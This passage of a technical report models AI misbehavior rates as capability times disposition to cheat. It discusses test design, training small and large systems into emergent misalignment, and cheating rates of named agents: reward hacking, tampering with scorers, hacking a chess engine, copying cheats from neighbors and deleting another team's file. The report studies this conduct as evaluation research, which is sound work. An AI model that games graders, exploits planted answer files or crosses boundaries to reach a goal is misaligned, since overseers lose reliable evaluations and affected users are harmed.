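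The compensatory model predicts too little misbehavior here but too much in section 2 because the analyst starts from different rates. If the model has to match the rates for systems weak in both traits and systems strong in both, it predicts that systems strong in only one will misbehave 13% of the time instead of 4.75%.

If the product model is right, multiplying the two rates on one diagonal of the table gives the same result as multiplying the two on the other: 0.0025 × 0.9025 = 0.0475 × 0.0475. This holds for any values of c and d, so the tester does not have to know them. However, the systems in each row must have the same capability, and the systems in each column must have the same disposition.

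However, the strong disposition has to be very strong for data to distinguish the two models. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.95, the product model would predict a misbehavior rate of 0.285 for the capable, inclined systems, and the compensatory model would predict 0.23. The models nearly agree when misbehavior is uncommon, so data from ordinary AI systems would not help much.

The test also needs many runs, mainly because systems with two weak traits rarely misbehave. If the product model is right, roughly 1,600 runs of each kind of system would give a 90% chance of rejecting the compensatory model at the usual 5% level. It would take about 11,000 runs of each kind to have the same chance of rejecting the product model if the compensatory model is right.

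Less extreme systems would take fewer runs to test. If the low values were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the rates would be 0.04, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.90, and the compensatory model would predict 0.57 for the last. The two run counts would fall to about 170 and 1,500.

Accidental exploits and false alarms could make the test misleading. If they put a floor of 0.02 under the original rates, the rates become 0.022, 0.067, 0.067 and 0.90. From the first three, the product model without a floor would predict 0.20 for the last, and the compensatory model 0.18. A tester might conclude that capability and disposition don't multiply, when the model only lacked a floor. Running the same scenarios with the shortcut removed would show how often the judges raise false alarms. Finding accidental exploits would require reading the logs.

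Passing the test would not prove that the product model is right. Four rates can rule out the compensatory model, but some intermediate models, such as those with μ slightly below 1, would predict nearly the same rates as the product model. A third level of each trait would make the test stricter. With c at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the misbehavior rates should be in the ratio 1 : 10 : 19 at every level of disposition. The product model has only five free parameters to fit nine rates, so it could fail in four independent ways.

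### Making a system that is inclined but unable

Systems with a strong disposition and little capability are the hardest to find, because a tester can't identify them from their behavior. The tester would have to make them, for example by training the same disposition into AI systems of several sizes. The tester could then give all of them a scenario that only the larger ones can exploit. Inducing emergent misalignment (section 3) is one possible way to train in the disposition.

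Training on wrong answers can make small AI systems behave harmfully. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then gave the systems prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes and harmful advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness averaged 0.07 before the training and rose to 0.80 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for mini and 0.73 for nano.

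These numbers may make the three systems look more alike than they are. The researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the most harmful one, so a system that was harmful once in ten tries could score as high as one that was harmful every time. They also trained nano with a much lower learning rate, so the three systems were not trained in quite the same way.

A larger study, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), found that the same training can have very different effects on systems of different sizes. The study trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight systems of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters to write insecure code, and trained other copies to write secure code for comparison. All the systems then completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

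Only two of the 12 open-weight systems became clearly more misaligned than their comparison copies in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 systems, the correlation between size and the effect of the training was 0.67. Finishing a sentence with a threat takes almost no skill, so the small systems probably behaved well because they didn't acquire the disposition, rather than because they lacked the capability.

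This would be a serious problem for the test with four kinds of system. Suppose the training gives the large system a d of 0.95, as intended, but the small one only 0.2. The small system would then misbehave in 1% of runs instead of 4.75%. A tester who assumed that both systems had the same disposition would use the product model to predict that the large system misbehaves in 19% of runs. The tester would observe 90% and wrongly reject the model.

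Reckless medical advice may work better than insecure code as training data. All 12 of the systems that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became more misaligned. But the effect was still stronger in larger systems, with a correlation of 0.90, so equal training would not produce equal dispositions.

Testers could instead adjust the training until the dispositions match. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each system every few steps and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the system had mostly learned the task. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, showed no significant misalignment after 8 of the 40 steps. Testers could save copies in the same way, run them all on items that even the smallest system can exploit, and choose copies of each size that misbehave in, say, 90% of cases. Training each system several times would be wise, since some became misaligned in one training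 run and not in the other.

Matching the systems by their stated intentions would be easier but less reliable. Vaugrante and colleagues described situations to their systems and had them choose between a harmless and a harmful option. Across 15 versions of the systems, these choices had a correlation of 0.90 with actual harmfulness. But after the researchers retrained the systems on correct trivia answers, the average score for harmful intentions fell to 0.09. Harmful behavior still averaged 0.43, so a tester who relied on stated intentions would have thought the disposition was nearly gone.

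The training would also have to instill the right disposition, because a system that has learned to threaten people is not necessarily inclined to use a grader's file. A more direct approach would be to reward systems for using answer files that are in plain sight, then test them on tasks where the file is hard to find. This training might also make them better at finding files. Recognition questions before and after the training would show whether it had.

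Prompts are an easier way to change a disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used seven system prompts, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other, and most systems' measured propensities followed the prompts closely. A prompt may change the temptation t and not the system's own δ, but it can still be used to test whether c and d multiply, because d depends on the sum of t and δ. A prompt that also includes hints about where to look would confound the test, because it would raise c. Weak systems may also fail to understand the prompt.

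The tester could avoid comparing systems of different sizes by changing the scenario instead. The test would then use two copies of one AI system, one trained to be inclined to cheat and one for comparison. Each copy does the task once with the grader's file in plain view and once with the file well hidden. Hiding the file lowers c, as using a weaker system would. The tester must still assume that a hidden file, once found, is as tempting as one in plain view. That may be wrong if the system takes the hiding as a sign that the file is off limits.

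Running both versions would be useful. If the product model passed the test with one system but failed it with systems of several sizes, the most likely reason would be that training had not given those systems all the same disposition.

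## If misbehavior rises or falls as AI systems improve, has their disposition changed?

When a developer's newer AI systems misbehave more often than its older ones, it is natural to conclude that they are more inclined to. But the misbehavior rate is c × d, so it can also rise because the newer systems are more able to misbehave. Here are two invented series of four successive systems. Capability rises in the same way in both, while disposition stays constant in one and improves in the other:

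| System | c | Constant d | Misbehavior rate | Improving d | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.40 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.15 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.05 | 4.75% |

If disposition stays constant, misbehavior becomes 19 times as common, although every system misbehaves in one in ten of the cases where it could. If disposition improves, the rate rises fivefold before it falls. After system 3, the developer might well conclude that its safety training was backfiring, even though d had dropped by more than half.

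From one system to the next, the rate is multiplied by the factor by which c changes and the factor by which d changes. Between systems 1 and 2, c grows sixfold, so d would have to fall by more than five sixths for the rate to fall. Between systems 3 and 4, c grows by a factor of only 1.36, and the fall in d easily outweighs it.

Because c is a probability, it can't grow past 1. The rate falls short of d by (1 − c)d, which is 95% of d for system 1 but only 5% for system 4, so the rate is closest to disposition in strong systems. In the series with constant disposition, the rate has almost reached its limit of 10% by system 4. Extending the average increase of 3 points per system would give a prediction of 12.5% for the next one, which is above that limit.

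### Rising and falling rates

A falling rate is easier to interpret than a rising one. If the newer system is at least as able to misbehave as the older one, a lower rate means that d has fallen by at least the same factor. If the rate is higher, d may have risen, stayed the same or fallen. It has risen only if the rate grew by a larger factor than c did.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which a later AI system misbehaved more often than an earlier one. The researchers told the systems to win against Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%. These two rates alone can't show whether disposition changed. If both systems took their opportunities equally often, o1-preview's c was at most 0.36/0.88 = 0.41. If a separate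 test showed that o1-preview could find and use such a hack in 60% of runs, o3 would have to be more disposed to cheat.

In most tests, a better system is also better at the honest task, so it has less to gain from cheating. That lowers the temptation t, and d falls even if the system's own disposition δ stays the same. With δ = −1, for example, lowering t from 1 to −1 lowers d from 0.50 to 0.12. A falling rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may therefore reflect better skills. The chess test does rule out this explanation, because o3 never won a game honestly. Tasks that none of the systems can do honestly would show whether δ has changed too.

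### Cheating rates in December 2026

Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Each rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, so each system gets at least 125 runs.

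The table compares these rates with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI systems. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests.

| System | Intelligence Index | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |
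| Gemini 4 Neon | not found | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not found | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not found | 62.8% |

Fable's index score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The others come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Astra's calculated from its five-point gain over its predecessor. A search in early December 2026 found no scores for the last three systems on the current (October) version of the index. Scores on earlier versions would not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of the tests.

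Suppose that Astra, Fable, Neon, Grok and Flash are all able to cheat in nearly every run. Then c is close to 1, each model's cheating rate is roughly equal to its d, and ranking the models by rate also ranks them by disposition in these scenarios. Astra would cheat at about one opportunity in 125, and Flash at more than three in five.

Leaving aside accidents and judging errors, d can't be lower than the misbehavior rate, even if c is unknown. Grok's average d over the scenarios is therefore at least 0.51 and Flash's at least 0.63. These high rates are good evidence of a strong disposition whatever the systems' capabilities, but a low rate could also come from low capability, so it needs a capability check. To be as disposed to cheat as Grok, Neon would have to be able to cheat in at most 16% of runs, Fable in at most 8% and Astra in at most 1.6%. It would be surprising if some of the strongest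 systems available were that bad at finding shortcuts, so disposition probably explains most of the gap between their rates and Grok's.

The order of Astra, Fable and Neon is less certain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable. Neon's 8.0% is barely outside that interval and has its own margin of error. If Astra's 0.8% is one cheat in 125 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 4.4%.

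In the same data, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 is at least as able to cheat, its disposition d is lower by a factor of about 3.4, or 1.8 if Opus 5.5's true rate is at the top of its interval. The rate for Opus 5 is also uncertain. The drop may be partly because Opus 5.5 is better at the honest tasks.

### What to check first

The most important check is whether the systems with low misbehavior rates noticed the opportunities they did not take. A high index score makes this likely but does not measure c. Systems' strengths also vary by field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but found it bad at software engineering, where many shortcuts are hidden.

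Cheating can also inflate capability scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs in which 22 AI systems attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the systems were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating inflated some systems' scores as much as fivefold. On a test like this, systems more inclined to cheat look more capable, so misbehavior would appear to rise with capability even if the two were unrelated.

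Some evidence suggests that recent systems are able to cheat. All but one of Kouremetis's 22 systems did so. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five systems in a UK AI Security Institute test did too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early set of coding tasks. The tasks were different from those behind Fable's 4.1%, so the two rates don't establish a trend. But the 80% rate is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's later systems avoid cheating because they can't think of ways to do it.

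Kouremetis also shows that systems able to cheat may rarely do so. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The same systems had already cheated far more often, so most of the fall must have been in d. In four systems, however, an instruction increased cheating, possibly because a system can learn from a list of forbidden methods which methods exist.

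A low rate of misbehavior may not last in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six AI systems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If the only effect of a cheating neighbor were to make every agent that had one able to cheat, the agents' disposition, d, would be 0.44, and the capability, c, of those without a cheating neighbor would be about 0.05. Their 2% rate of cheating would then be far lower than their disposition to cheat.

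An example can also make cheating seem acceptable, which would raise t. Vaid's results suggest that both happen. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so apparent permission can't be the whole explanation. But nearly all agents copied it when it was labeled as accepted.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a good basis for the missing check. It plants cheats in command-line tasks so that software can detect their use, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about them. Its prompts are meant to discourage cheating, so they may change disposition as well as capability. Adding recognition and instruction versions, as in section 5, would give an estimate of c for each task.

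The high rates may include accidents, so they need checking. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. An agent might do this because it doesn't care about the other team or because it never found out that the file was in use. If the second explanation is common among weaker systems, part of their rate comes from incompetence, and making them more capable would lower the rate.

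### How errors in capability distort a trend

A small error in c matters most when c is low (section 4). If each c in the series with improving disposition could be wrong by 0.03 in either direction, d is between 0.048 and 0.052 for system 4, but between 0.25 and 1 for system 1.

Systematic errors can create a trend, unlike random errors, which make one harder to see. Suppose a capability test gives away part of the answer, which helps weak systems most. In the series with constant disposition, the test measures c as 0.15, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.96 instead of 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The estimates of d are then 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.10, so disposition seems to triple even though it never changed.

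Refusals can hide an improvement in disposition. A tester who counts refused instructions as failures underestimates c and overestimates d (section 5). Newer systems may refuse more often because of better safety training, and that training would then make their disposition look worse.

### Reporting disposition

A test report should give the raw misbehavior rate with the number of runs, the measured c and how the testers obtained it, and an interval for d. Where c is too low for a useful interval, it should say "not estimable". Suppose the testers of the series with improving disposition did 400 free-choice runs and 200 capability runs per system and happened to observe exactly the true rates. Using the standard error formula from section 5, they would report:

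| System | Misbehavior | Measured c | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 400 (2%) | 0.05 | not estimable (above about 0.16) |
| 2 | 36 of 400 (9%) | 0.30 | 0.30 (0.21 to 0.44) |
| 3 | 42 of 400 (10.5%) | 0.70 | 0.15 (0.11 to 0.20) |
| 4 | 19 of 400 (4.75%) | 0.95 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.08) |

These results show that disposition improved from system 2 to system 4, even though misbehavior first became more common. They don't show whether disposition improved from system 1 to system 2, because system 1's interval, from 0.16 to 1, is too wide.

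Testers should choose the cutoff for "not estimable" before they see the results. A reasonable rule is to use the label when the interval covers more than half of the range from 0 to 1. The lower limit is still worth reporting in that case, since system 1's eight cases of misbehavior are some evidence about its disposition. If a system never misbehaves during testing, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 3/(cn), as in section 4.

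The rate, c and d should also refer to the same scenarios and incentives. An average over 25 scenarios can rise because a new system can exploit five more of them, so it helps to report a separate trend for the scenarios that every system in the series can exploit. Incentives can affect systems differently, as goal conflict did in the UK study, so pooling runs with and without an incentive can hide a change.

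### Leaving out incapable systems

When d can't be estimated for some systems, leaving them out of a trend is better than setting their d to zero, but it can also mislead. Suppose six developers each release one system a year. Two of them always release systems with d = 0.05, and the other four always release systems with d = 0.20. In the first year, only the first two developers' systems are capable enough for d to be estimated, so the average is 0.05. A year later, all six developers' systems are capable enough, and the average is 0.15. Disposition seems to have become three times worse, but the average rose only because it now includes the other four developers' systems.

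Comparing each developer's new system with its previous one avoids this problem, as long as both have estimates. A report that gives only an average should at least include the number of systems it leaves out each year and the names of their developers.

Testers must decide whether to leave a system out based on its measured c, not on whether it misbehaved. If a tester assumes that systems with clean records were unable to misbehave and excludes them, capable systems that behaved well are lost from the sample. Among fully capable systems with d = 0.01, 37% will have a clean record after 100 runs. The rest will misbehave in 1.6% of runs on average, so the tester would overestimate d by more than half.
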